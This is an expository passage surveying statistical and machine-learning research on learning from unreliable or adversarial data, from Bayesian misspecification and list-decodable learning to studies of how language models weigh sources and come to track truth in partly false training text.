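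Robert Berk studied the general form of this failure in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's confidence ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that, for a very broad class of models, confidence gathers around the hypotheses closest to the actual source of the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training a language model reduces this same divergence. In the barn example, the divergence of the reports from what honest inspectors would produce is about 0.02 if half of the barns are full and 0.38 if a fifth are, so the learner settles on 50%.

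Sometimes a single false hypothesis is closest to the data, and Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which confidence settles on one hypothesis even though the model may be wrong. The learner then becomes more certain as it gets more data. But his earlier paper showed that confidence may never settle. Suppose half of the reports say "full", in random order, and the villager considers only 40% and 60%, which are equally close to the data. Each "full" multiplies his odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each other report divides them by 1.5. At some point, chance will produce enough extra "full" reports to make him almost certain of 60%. Later, enough extra reports of the other kind will make him almost certain of 40%, and he will keep switching between the two for as long as the reports continue.

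The villager would do better to allow for dishonest inspectors. The hypothesis that 20% of barns are full and the inspectors report half of the empty ones as full fits the reports perfectly, so it would soon become more probable than either of his original hypotheses. But the hypothesis that 60% are full and the inspectors are honest fits just as well, and he can't tell from the reports which of the two is true. Considering more possibilities has left him in doubt, but this is better than being certain of a falsehood, because he now has a reason to go and look in a barn.

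### When most of the data is false

Learning from data can be useful even when more than half of it might be false, as Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). They assumed that a fraction *a* of the data is genuine and made no assumption about the rest, which an adversary might have written. If *a* is one half, the false data could be a copy of the genuine data, shifted by some large amount, and nothing in the data would show which half was genuine. But the learner could still narrow the answer to two candidates. Charikar and colleagues therefore let the learner give a short list of answers and required only that one of them be nearly right, an approach called list-decodable learning.

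For example, suppose 300 farmers report their wheat yield per hectare. A hundred of them are honest, and their yields vary around the district's true average with a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes. One grain dealer has paid another hundred to report poor yields, and a rival dealer has paid the remaining hundred to report excellent ones. The reports form three clusters of equal size, around 2, 3 and 5 tonnes.

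The average of all the reports is 3.3 tonnes, which isn't close to the centre of any cluster, and no cluster contains a majority of the reports. A learner that knows only that a third of the farmers are honest, and how much honest farmers' yields vary, can't tell which cluster is theirs, but it can narrow the answer to 2, 3 or 5 tonnes. There can be at most three candidates, because each needs a separate cluster containing at least a third of the reports.

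Now somebody the learner trusts weighs the crop from one randomly chosen hectare and gets 3.1 tonnes. This is half a standard deviation from 3 tonnes, but more than five standard deviations from 2 tonnes and more than nine from 5 tonnes, so the learner can choose 3 with confidence. Charikar and colleagues call this setup the semi-verified model, and the examples known to be correct are the trusted set. The learner still needs the reports, because the mean of a hundred honest ones is accurate to about 0.02 tonnes, whereas the weighed hectare alone would have given the average only to within about 0.2. But it needs the weighed hectare to know which hundred reports to use.

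A longer list of candidates needs only a slightly larger trusted set. The number of trusted examples the learner needs to choose among m candidates grows with the logarithm of m, because each example can rule out a good share of the remaining candidates.

The dealers could do better by staying close to the truth. If they paid all 200 of their farmers to report about 3.2 tonnes, there would be one cluster with an average of 3.13, and the learner would not notice anything wrong, but its answer would still be close to the truth. The result holds mainly because false reports can't shift the answer much if they resemble the genuine ones, and form their own clusters if they differ greatly. When a is one half or less, Charikar and colleagues guarantee that the best candidate for an average is within about 1/√a standard deviations of the truth, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 1.7 standard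 deviations if a third of the data is genuine and ten if only a hundredth is.

Researchers later improved this for data that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), but until recently the error still grew as the genuine share shrank. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could include a much more accurate candidate. They call a candidate average consistent if genuine data centred on it, making up a fraction a of the total, could be hidden in the data that the learner sees. These are the possibilities that the data can't exclude, so the list has to include something close to each of them. For normally distributed data with a known spread, they prove that to get within e standard deviations of the truth the list needs about

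exp[(ln 1/a)² ÷ e²]

candidates, with some constant multiplying the exponent. The length doesn't depend on how many quantities each data point records, and no method can guarantee a list that is substantially shorter in general.

The result shows that high accuracy is possible, but the list of candidates must grow very quickly to achieve it. If the unknown constant is 1 and a quarter of the data is genuine, a list of about 2,200 candidates would include one within half a standard deviation of the truth. To get within a tenth, the list would need more than 10⁸³ candidates, which is more than any computer could write out. The trusted set grows much more slowly, from about 30 examples to about 19,000 on the same assumption.

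The genuine share of the data can be far smaller when the questions have yes/no answers. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers a crowd of reviewers who each answer ten such questions, chosen at random from a large set. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes/no questions. If more than one reviewer in 1,024 is honest and makes no mistakes, then, given enough reviewers, the correct answers to any ten questions will appear in more than one in 1,024 reviews of those questions. The learner can therefore reject any set of answers that is rarer than this. It can always reject at least one, because 1,024 different sets can't each appear in more than a 1,024th of the reviews. Combining these rejections across all groups of ten questions leaves a limited number of substantially different answer sheets. The learner can then pick one that is nearly right by using a number of verified answers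 that doesn't grow with the number of questions.

The method fails when exactly one in 1,024 reviewers is honest, because the dishonest reviewers can make every set of answers equally common, and the data then contains no information. For example, with two questions per reviewer, if a quarter of reviewers correctly answer "yes, yes", the rest can divide themselves equally among the other three combinations. Meister and Valiant's theorem also requires on the order of 100¹⁰ reviewers for questions about 100 barns and ten answers from each reviewer, so the one-in-1,024 limit holds in principle, but no survey could reach it.

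The method in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs a larger share of reliable people but far fewer answers. The paper mentions a survey in which more than 60% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, though the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that only 20% of a crowd is reliable, and that these people never make mistakes. If more than 80% of the crowd gives the same answer, some of the reliable people must be among them, so the answer is right. If the crowd is more divided, the learner asks a trusted expert and drops everyone who disagrees with the expert. Unreliable people therefore risk removal if they lie and do no harm if they tell the truth.

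Zeng and Shen prove that a version of this procedure works with a fixed number of questions to the expert, however much data the crowd labels. The reliable people can make occasional mistakes, but if they are 20% of the crowd, the guarantee requires each of them to be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on any question.

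## How can a learner work out which sources to trust?

Zeng and Shen's learner could tell which members of a crowd were reliable because it already had an expert it trusted. Most learners have to decide whom to trust without one. Source reliability is the probability that what a source says on a subject is true, and a learner can estimate it by comparing the source's past reports with what happened. This works for weather forecasters. Bruno, whose schoolbooks left out his country's invasion of its neighbour, can't do it for historians because he can't observe the events they describe. He can only check whether what a historian says fits what he already believes.

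### How trust and belief change together

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this problem in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. The hearer doesn't know which, so each report changes both her confidence in the claim and her trust in the source, meaning the probability she gives to its being reliable.

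Suppose she gives the claim a probability of h and trusts the source to degree r. There are two ways she could hear the source assert the claim. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability hr, or the source is unreliable and its coin came up "yes", which has probability (1 − r)/2. Her new trust is the reliable case's share of the total:

new trust = hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)/2]

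If the source denies the claim, 1 − h takes the place of h.

Because of his schooling, Bruno gives a probability of only 0.1 to the true claim that his country invaded its neighbour. He meets two strangers and gives each a 0.5 chance of being reliable. He assumes that a reliable stranger tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. If the first tells him that the invasion happened, his trust in her falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17. If the second tells him that it didn't, his trust in that man rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64. Correctly applying Bayes' rule therefore leads Bruno to trust the stranger who told him something false more than the one who told him the truth.

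Hearing the truth from the woman does at least raise Bruno's confidence in it from 0.1 to 0.25. But if he hears both strangers, their reports cancel out and his confidence stays at 0.1. His trust is then 0.07 in the woman and 0.60 in the man, both a little lower than before, because two people who contradict each other can't both be reliable. If the strangers next disagree about something on which he has no opinion, he will give the man's answer a probability of 0.77. In this way, an error from one history lesson can spread to subjects the school never taught.

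The woman can win Bruno's trust by talking about things he can check. Suppose he has heard only her, and she then answers five yes/no questions about which mountain roads are open. He checks, and all five answers are right. An unreliable source gets each answer right half the time, so each correct answer doubles the odds that she is reliable, and his trust rises from 0.17 to 0.86. If he then reconsiders what she told him about the invasion, his confidence in it rises from 0.25 to 0.88. But if he remembers only his conclusion and not who told him, his confidence will stay at 0.25.

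### When it helps to judge a source by what it says

The philosopher Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows a source any degree of reliability, from always wrong to always right. Simulations of his model and of Bovens and Hartmann's measured how accurate a hearer's belief was after ten reports from one source. A hearer who started with no opinion about the claim gained almost nothing by adjusting her trust in the source. She ended up about as accurate as a hearer who assumed throughout that the source's reliability was about two-thirds.

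Olsson's model can represent a source that is always wrong, but a learner who reasons by it would not detect one. A systematic liar's reports about a single claim all agree with one another, just as an honest source's do. If the learner starts out trusting the source even slightly, the first few lies persuade her of the falsehood, and the rest then seem to confirm that the source is reliable.

Judging sources by content did help a hearer who knew how often claims of that kind are true, if the source was wrong more often than right. For instance, someone who knows that a disease is rare has good reason to distrust a test that keeps finding it. But the same knowledge did harm when a highly reliable source reported on claims that were nearly always true or nearly always false. Olsson's hearer then relied so heavily on her expectations that she virtually ignored the reports, and she did worse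 than the hearer with fixed trust.

Bruno is worse off than any of these hearers. He has a strong expectation, but it came from a schoolbook, not from knowing how often countries start wars.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources, including sources that share a background, and found some evidence that people reason roughly as Bovens and Hartmann suggest.

Different starting levels of trust can also make people's beliefs diverge. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that people can polarise even when their existing opinions don't distort how they read the evidence, though such distortion is a common explanation. For example, suppose Anna and Bruno are both undecided about a claim that one newspaper asserts and another denies. Anna trusts the first newspaper at 0.8 and the second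 at 0.2, and Bruno does the reverse. After reading both, Anna gives the claim a probability of 0.86 and Bruno gives it 0.14.

### Five sources or one?

A learner that can't tell which sources are reliable might go with the majority. If five sources each give the right answer to a yes/no question 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if four of them copied the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because all five give the fifth source's answer.

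Copying has a larger effect on how confident the learner should be. If five independent sources of this kind all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If they are all copies of one source, the probability is still 70%. A learner that mistakes copies for independent sources will therefore be far too confident.

If only three of the five sources are copies of one another, they still form a majority on every question, so the two independent sources never affect the result. Counting the three copies as one vote would raise the majority's accuracy from 70% to 78%.

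The best evidence of copying is a shared mistake. Suppose each question has one right answer and ten equally likely wrong ones. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time will give the same wrong answer to about 0.9% of questions, but a source and its copy will do so on 30%. So a shared mistake is about 33 times as likely if one source copied the other. A shared correct answer is only about 1.4 times as likely, since accurate sources are often both right anyway.

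This test needs someone who can recognise the mistakes. A learner that doesn't know the ministry's freight and mill records are false won't count their agreement with the bulletin as a shared mistake. The test also assumes that independent sources make different mistakes, but they often make the same one. The survey respondents who took Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania didn't have to copy one another to give the same wrong answer.

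### Estimating truth and reliability together

A learner with many sources and many questions can try to work out at the same time which sources are reliable and which answers are true. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a well-known method for estimating how often different doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the correct diagnosis. The learner guesses how accurate each source is, uses those guesses to work out the likely answers, uses the answers to revise the guesses, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

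Suppose three newspapers, the *Herald*, the *Courier* and the *Valley News*, answer the same four yes/no questions about the district. The *Herald* and the *Courier* agree on all four. The *Valley News* agrees with them on only two.

1. The learner starts by assuming that each newspaper is right 80% of the time. Each newspaper's answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4.
2. Where all three agree, the odds for their answer are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. Where the *Valley News* disagrees, the odds against it are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1, so the majority's answer has a probability of 0.8.
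3. Each newspaper's new accuracy is the average probability of its answers. This is 0.89 for the *Herald* and the *Courier* and 0.59 for the *Valley News*.
4. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives 0.98 and 0.51.

These estimates are reasonable if the *Herald* and the *Courier* each send out their own reporters. But suppose that both print whatever the ministry sends them, that the ministry lied about two of the four questions, and that only the *Valley News* sent out reporters. The printed answers are the same, so the learner still gives 0.98 to the two newspapers that are right half the time and 0.51 to the one that is always right.

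Different starting figures can reverse this result. If the learner starts the *Valley News* at 0.99, perhaps because an inspector has checked its past reports, and leaves the other two at 0.8, repeating the calculation brings the *Valley News* to about 0.92 and each of the others to 0.5. The learner can't identify the honest newspaper from the answers alone, because the same four sets of answers fit both conclusions.

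Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a method of this kind to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 2.8 billion simple facts, such as people's nationalities, extracted from web pages by 16 programs. The programs often made extraction errors, which were far more common than false statements on the pages themselves. A learner that ignored these errors would underrate accurate sites, so the method also estimates how accurate each program is.

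The method produced trust scores for about 119 million pages, and they differed greatly from measures of popularity. The team inspected 100 websites with high trust scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. PageRank rates a page by the links that lead to it. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

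The method relies on many sites stating the same fact, and on the truth being more common than any single error. When Dong and colleagues set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a large database of facts, the average squared error of the method's estimates of whether individual facts were true fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Some of this gain may be artificial, because many of the answers used to score the method also came from Freebase. They did not solve the problem of copying. Techniques for detecting it existed, but nobody had managed to apply them to billions of web pages.

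### Can a language model learn which sources to trust?

Developers don't normally give a language model a list of reliable sources, but it might learn from its corpus which kinds of text agree with the rest. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned (further trained) the model on questions and answers that used the aliases. One answer might say that xyz was a queen. Separate lines of text defined the aliases, each starting with one of two random strings of letters that served as source tags. Definitions with one tag matched the answers, for example by saying that xyz was Cleopatra. Those with the other tag didn't match, such as one saying that abc was Socrates when the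 answers said that abc had lived in the UK.

In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, some under each tag, with no questions or answers to show which were right. It still learned more from the definitions under the consistent tag, since it afterwards answered more questions about those aliases as if the definitions were true. The effect was small but clear over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

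Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When a tag matched the answers only half the time, the model did not use it. When 95% of the definitions under the good tag were true and 95% of those under the bad tag were false, the model absorbed the false definitions under the good tag more than the true ones under the bad tag, even though its training data included answers that showed which were false. As with Bruno, the source's reputation had more influence than evidence about the particular claim.

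When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions under a tag it had never seen than on those under the consistent tag, and they say they are unsure why. When they combined the two rounds of training into one, the model did better on the consistent tag than on the new one, as expected. The experiment shows that the model treated the two familiar tags differently, but it is less clear that the model had learned to trust the consistent tag. It may only have learned to discount the other.

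It is also uncertain how the model does this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues searched its internal activity for a trace of which tag had introduced each alias, but found none in their standard set-up. The model therefore probably doesn't recall the source when it answers. They suspect that the first round of training changed the model so that learning a definition under the good tag also shifts its answers to related questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability because that reliability would explain the rest of its training data.

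The good tag gained influence because the text it marked agreed with the other training data, and a false source could gain influence the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings might support one another well enough to mislead a model.

### Formal style and the majority

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, give more direct evidence that models favor whatever agrees with the majority. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. A newspaper-style biography might give a woman's birthplace as Nanjing, and a novel-style one might give it as Paris. The model favored newspaper style over novel style 64% of the time, newspaper style over social media posts 61% of the time, and correct spelling over bad spelling 60% of the time. It had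 no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Among Pythia models, larger ones had a stronger preference for newspaper style.

These preferences are sensible if careful writers are more often right, but they are easy to create or reverse. Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral texts that mostly supported one group's claims. The model then tended to favor that group's claims about other people, for whom there was no supporting text. It could also learn to favor volumes of a single newspaper numbered below 1,000 over later ones. When the supporting texts agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the model came to favor novels over newspapers.

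If this explains the models' original preference for formal text, a model trained on writing from a country where newspapers, schoolbooks and most other texts repeat the ministry's figures would learn to trust text in the ministry's style. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial biographies and did not test how the preference arises in the original training.

### Labelling sources during training

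Developers could help a model by labelling each training text with its source. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, and the model stored much less useful knowledge as a result. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text recovered much of the loss. In practice, the name of a good website could serve the same purpose, and the model could learn for itself which names to favour. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, "useful" in this experiment depended on how often texts on a subject appeared, not on whether they agreed with other data, so the ministry's bulletins would count as useful too.

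Later work tried labels on real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text for most of the training, then removed the addresses so that the finished model could work without them. This sped up training by as much as 33%, for reasons that remained unclear. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a noticeable speedup only from detailed labels, such as web addresses or fine-grained quality scores, and not from broad categories. Labels may also have a drawback. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they made a model worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short extract.

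A model that trains faster does not necessarily believe fewer falsehoods. Labelling false documents as false has also had disappointing results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on false documents that opened with a warning that they were false. The models could easily recognise the warnings when asked about them, but the training still made them more likely to believe the claims. The warnings weakened the beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false.

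### Sources in the prompt

By 2026, much of the research concerned a different situation, in which an already trained model reads sources while answering a question, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. The model is given the name of the source, so it doesn't need to have learned anything about where its own beliefs came from.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory claims about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. They reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

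Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found much weaker effects with real sources. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a news site had given a different figure, and measured how far each model changed its answer. They used 132 sites that had published reliability ratings. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and not false ones, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. The models tested included GPT-5 but none released in 2026.

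The two results can both be right. Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source on subjects the models had no prior knowledge of, so the source label was almost the only evidence available. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared individual news sites on questions the models already had answers to. A model may have learned that governments are generally more credible than strangers online without using its knowledge of particular newspapers.

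When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate the reliability of each newspaper's site, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had some information about the newspapers. Reliability also had more effect on a model's answer when the model had to rate the site before reconsidering. The change in the answer then had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's own rating, so the model still used its rating only partly.

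Telling a model that a source is bad doesn't work reliably either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a subject from a reputable source and a dubious one, with instructions to ignore the dubious one. When the dubious source was Reddit, it influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries, as judged by another model. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models four-option questions along with a prediction and how often the predictor was right. A prediction that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and one that is never right rules out the option it names, but two models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases.

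A source's track record may be more useful to a model than a label alone. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that models can base their trust in other participants on their past exchanges. It also raises the question of how far a good record on one kind of claim should carry over to another. This matters because a source can be reliable on one subject but not another. If a learner found the ministry's weather reports accurate and concluded that the ministry was reliable, it would also believe the ministry's harvest figures, even if they were false.

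## What do language models learn from text that is partly false?

Most of the text used to train a language model is not reliably labeled as true or false, and some of it contradicts the rest. Researchers first studied this problem by asking trained models questions that many people get wrong. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions, to measure how often models repeat common misconceptions. It became the standard test of truthfulness, partly because making models larger did not by itself stop them from repeating these misconceptions.

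By 2026 a good score on TruthfulQA meant much less. Lin and her co-authors released a new version in 2025, with two options per question, because models could often find the right answer in the original multiple-choice format by comparing the options. Current models score close to people on the new version, but the wording of its answers also offers clues to which are correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier that saw only the answers. Using six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, it told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time. Negations helped most, since the right reply to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Removing the pairs with the strongest wording clues left 476 of the 790, and on these the classifier did little better than chance.

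The persona hypothesis is a popular explanation of why models repeat falsehoods in some contexts but not others. Nitish Joshi and colleagues applied it to truthfulness in 2024. As *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises it, a model learns to group writers as truthful or untruthful, and infers which kind wrote the text it is given. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a broader version from 2026, the Persona Selection Model, in which a model constantly picks the persona that best suits its context, because learning to predict text inclines it to take on the writer's role. Training can produce this behaviour only if working out whether a passage is truthful helps the model predict what comes next.

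### Why predicting text can reward tracking the truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that recognising whether statements are true helps a model predict text if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call the idea that text follows this pattern the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

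A simplified corpus shows how much this could help. Each passage makes two claims about unrelated things, such as the capital of a country and the nationality of a politician. Both claims are correct in a share r of the passages, and in the rest each is chosen at random from 1,000 possible answers. Suppose the model has memorised the correct answers and must predict the second claim.

1. If it ignores the first claim, the best it can do is to give the correct answer a probability of about r and divide the remainder equally among the thousand possibilities.
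2. If it compares the first claim with what it has memorised, it knows almost for certain which kind of passage it is reading. After a correct claim, it can give the correct answer a probability of nearly 1. After an incorrect one, it can treat all thousand answers as equally likely.

Using base-2 logarithms, we can measure the loss in bits. When r is one half, a model that ignores the first claim has a loss of 1 bit on a true passage and about 11 on a false one, or 6 on average. A model that checks the first claim has almost no loss on a true passage and about 10 bits on a false one, or 5 on average. Keeping track of one yes/no fact, whether the passage is true, therefore reduces the average loss by 1 bit. As the number of possible answers grows, this reduction approaches H(r), the function used earlier to measure how much information an unreliable witness destroys. The reduction is largest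 when half of the passages are true, and falls to 0.47 bits when 90% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false events cluster within news articles. They used 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or less certain. Of the roughly 71,000 definite labels, 2.1% were "false". The probability that two events from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if false events were scattered at random. So if one event is false, the chance that another in the same article is false is about 4% instead of 2%.

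This tendency is slight, and it may show only that denials cluster, not that errors or lies do. Labels of this type normally record whether an event happened according to the article, so an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would count as "false".

### How a small model learns the difference

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer (the standard design for language models) on an artificial corpus like the one above to see whether the model would exploit co-occurrence. The corpus had 512 subjects and 512 possible answers, and 99% of its passages were true. Training went through two phases.

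1. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorised the correct answers. It then predicted the correct answer with near certainty even in false passages.
2. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, it abruptly began to distinguish the two kinds of passage. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted measurements of the model's internal activity, could now tell whether a passage was true. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct answer after a false claim.

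The model detects a false claim by something like subtraction. Its one layer combines what it has stored about the subject with what it has stored about the answer in the text. The two largely cancel if they match and leave a large remainder if they don't. The model then rescales the whole signal to a fixed length, as most transformers do. After a false claim, the remainder takes up more of that length and leaves less for the prediction of what comes next, so that prediction is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that a linear classifier could not separate true claims from false ones without the rescaling.

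Reducing the share of false passages delayed the second phase but did not prevent it, even when only one in a thousand was false. When every passage was true, the trained model never learned to distinguish true from false, although the simplified version did. A learner may need some false examples to learn to recognise falsehood.

Small transformers that learned from short English sentences went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also found an effect that their hypothesis predicts in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, though they don't claim that large models use the same mechanism. They had the model complete sentences about which language somebody speaks. It gave the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They could raise that probability again by shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates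 true sentences from false ones.

In the artificial corpus, however, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in training. Ravfogel and colleagues state this explicitly, and they similarly describe the "truth" that researchers have found inside real models as consistency with the majority of the training examples. Suppose again that nine in ten texts about the first harvest give the ministry's figure of 150 tonnes. A model that learned to separate "true" from "false" in this way would class 150 as true and the local newspaper's 100 as false. It might then give less weight to the newspaper's claims on other subjects, much as Bruno came to distrust the stranger who told him about the invasion.

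### Random errors and coherent errors

The artificial corpus is also convenient because its false answers are random, so false passages are always harder to predict than true ones. If a ministry multiplies every harvest figure by 1.5, the false figures are just as easy to predict as the true ones.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared two kinds of error by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

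Half of the solutions in each corpus are correct, so a model that matched the corpus perfectly would give the correct solutions half of the probability. To find out whether a model gives them more, Krestnikov takes the probability of the correct solution and of every wrong solution that his program could have generated for the problem, and calculates the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

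When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, and the figure was 59.4% on a second corpus of a different design. When the errors followed a coherent rule, the correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Their share fell below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones got between 46.7% and 49.3%.

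We should expect the coherent result, since two consistent systems of arithmetic that appear equally often are like the two accounts of the district. The nine extra points in the random case need more explanation, because a perfect fit would give 50% there as well. Presumably the model fits the correct solutions better because they follow rules, while it has to memorise each random error separately. If so, the preference for truth comes from an imperfect fit to the data, and better training could reduce it.

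Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models, using problems that had not appeared in training. He also added a third kind of corpus, in which the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of about ten wrong answers was given. A model can learn such a pattern. The table gives the correct solution's share in each case, for solutions of equal length.

| Parameters | Random errors | One coherent false rule | Errors chosen by a learnable pattern |
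|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

The 474-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 65% of the probability when the only alternative was the wrong answer that the pattern selects. The correct solution's share of the total was lower because the model also gave some probability to other wrong answers, perhaps because it was less sure of the arithmetic. The figures in the last column therefore don't mean that the models preferred the falsehood.

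The results for random errors are also somewhat tentative, because Krestnikov trained the models above a billion parameters only twice in each condition, and none of the models in the table completed a full pass through its corpus. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design gave correct solutions only 51.2% of the time when the errors were random, so the preference for correct solutions may depend on design as well as size.

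In a similar experiment, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced every name according to a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". When shown both versions of a new paragraph, models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered text favoured the original in 46% to 49% of cases. The altered paragraphs were somewhat longer on average, which makes the comparison less exact, but there was no sign that the models had identified the real geography.

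### When coherent falsehoods lose, and when they win

In one case, the models assigned more probability to correct solutions than to solutions that followed a coherent false rule. The rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 55.6% of the probability, and the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, gave them 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear which coherent false rules a model will rate as less probable than the correct ones.

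In another experiment, Krestnikov added calculations that checked one result against another. Models then favoured the correct solution over a coherent false one in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without them. One possible explanation is that a false rule is harder to sustain when its results have to agree with other calculations. But Krestnikov measured this effect only by comparing solutions in pairs, a method he now considers unreliable in many cases.

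Models also favour coherent falsehoods much more often when the falsehoods are more common than the truth. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 53% of pairs when true and false solutions were equally common, in 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

Random errors influence a model less, even when they outnumber correct solutions, because they don't reinforce one another. The 86-million-parameter model was trained on problems that each appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors. It gave the correct solutions 36% of the probability, although they made up only 20% of the solutions.

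### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper made stronger claims, arguing that models favour the truth because it compresses better. On this account, a few rules cover all the correct solutions, whereas a more complicated system of errors takes more space to store. The main evidence was an experiment in which each wrong solution followed a false rule chosen at random from a set. The smallest model favoured the correct solution in 47% of pairs when the set had one rule, 79% when it had two, and 90% when it had ten.

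The rise came from the method of measurement. Suppose a model matches the frequencies in its training data, giving the correct solution to a problem a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong solutions 0.05. The correct solution wins every comparison with a single wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together are equally probable. When Krestnikov counted all the wrong solutions together, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

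He therefore withdrew three claims:

1. that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system
2. that correct solutions do worse than chance against coherent errors
3. that the preference for truth appears in models of every size.

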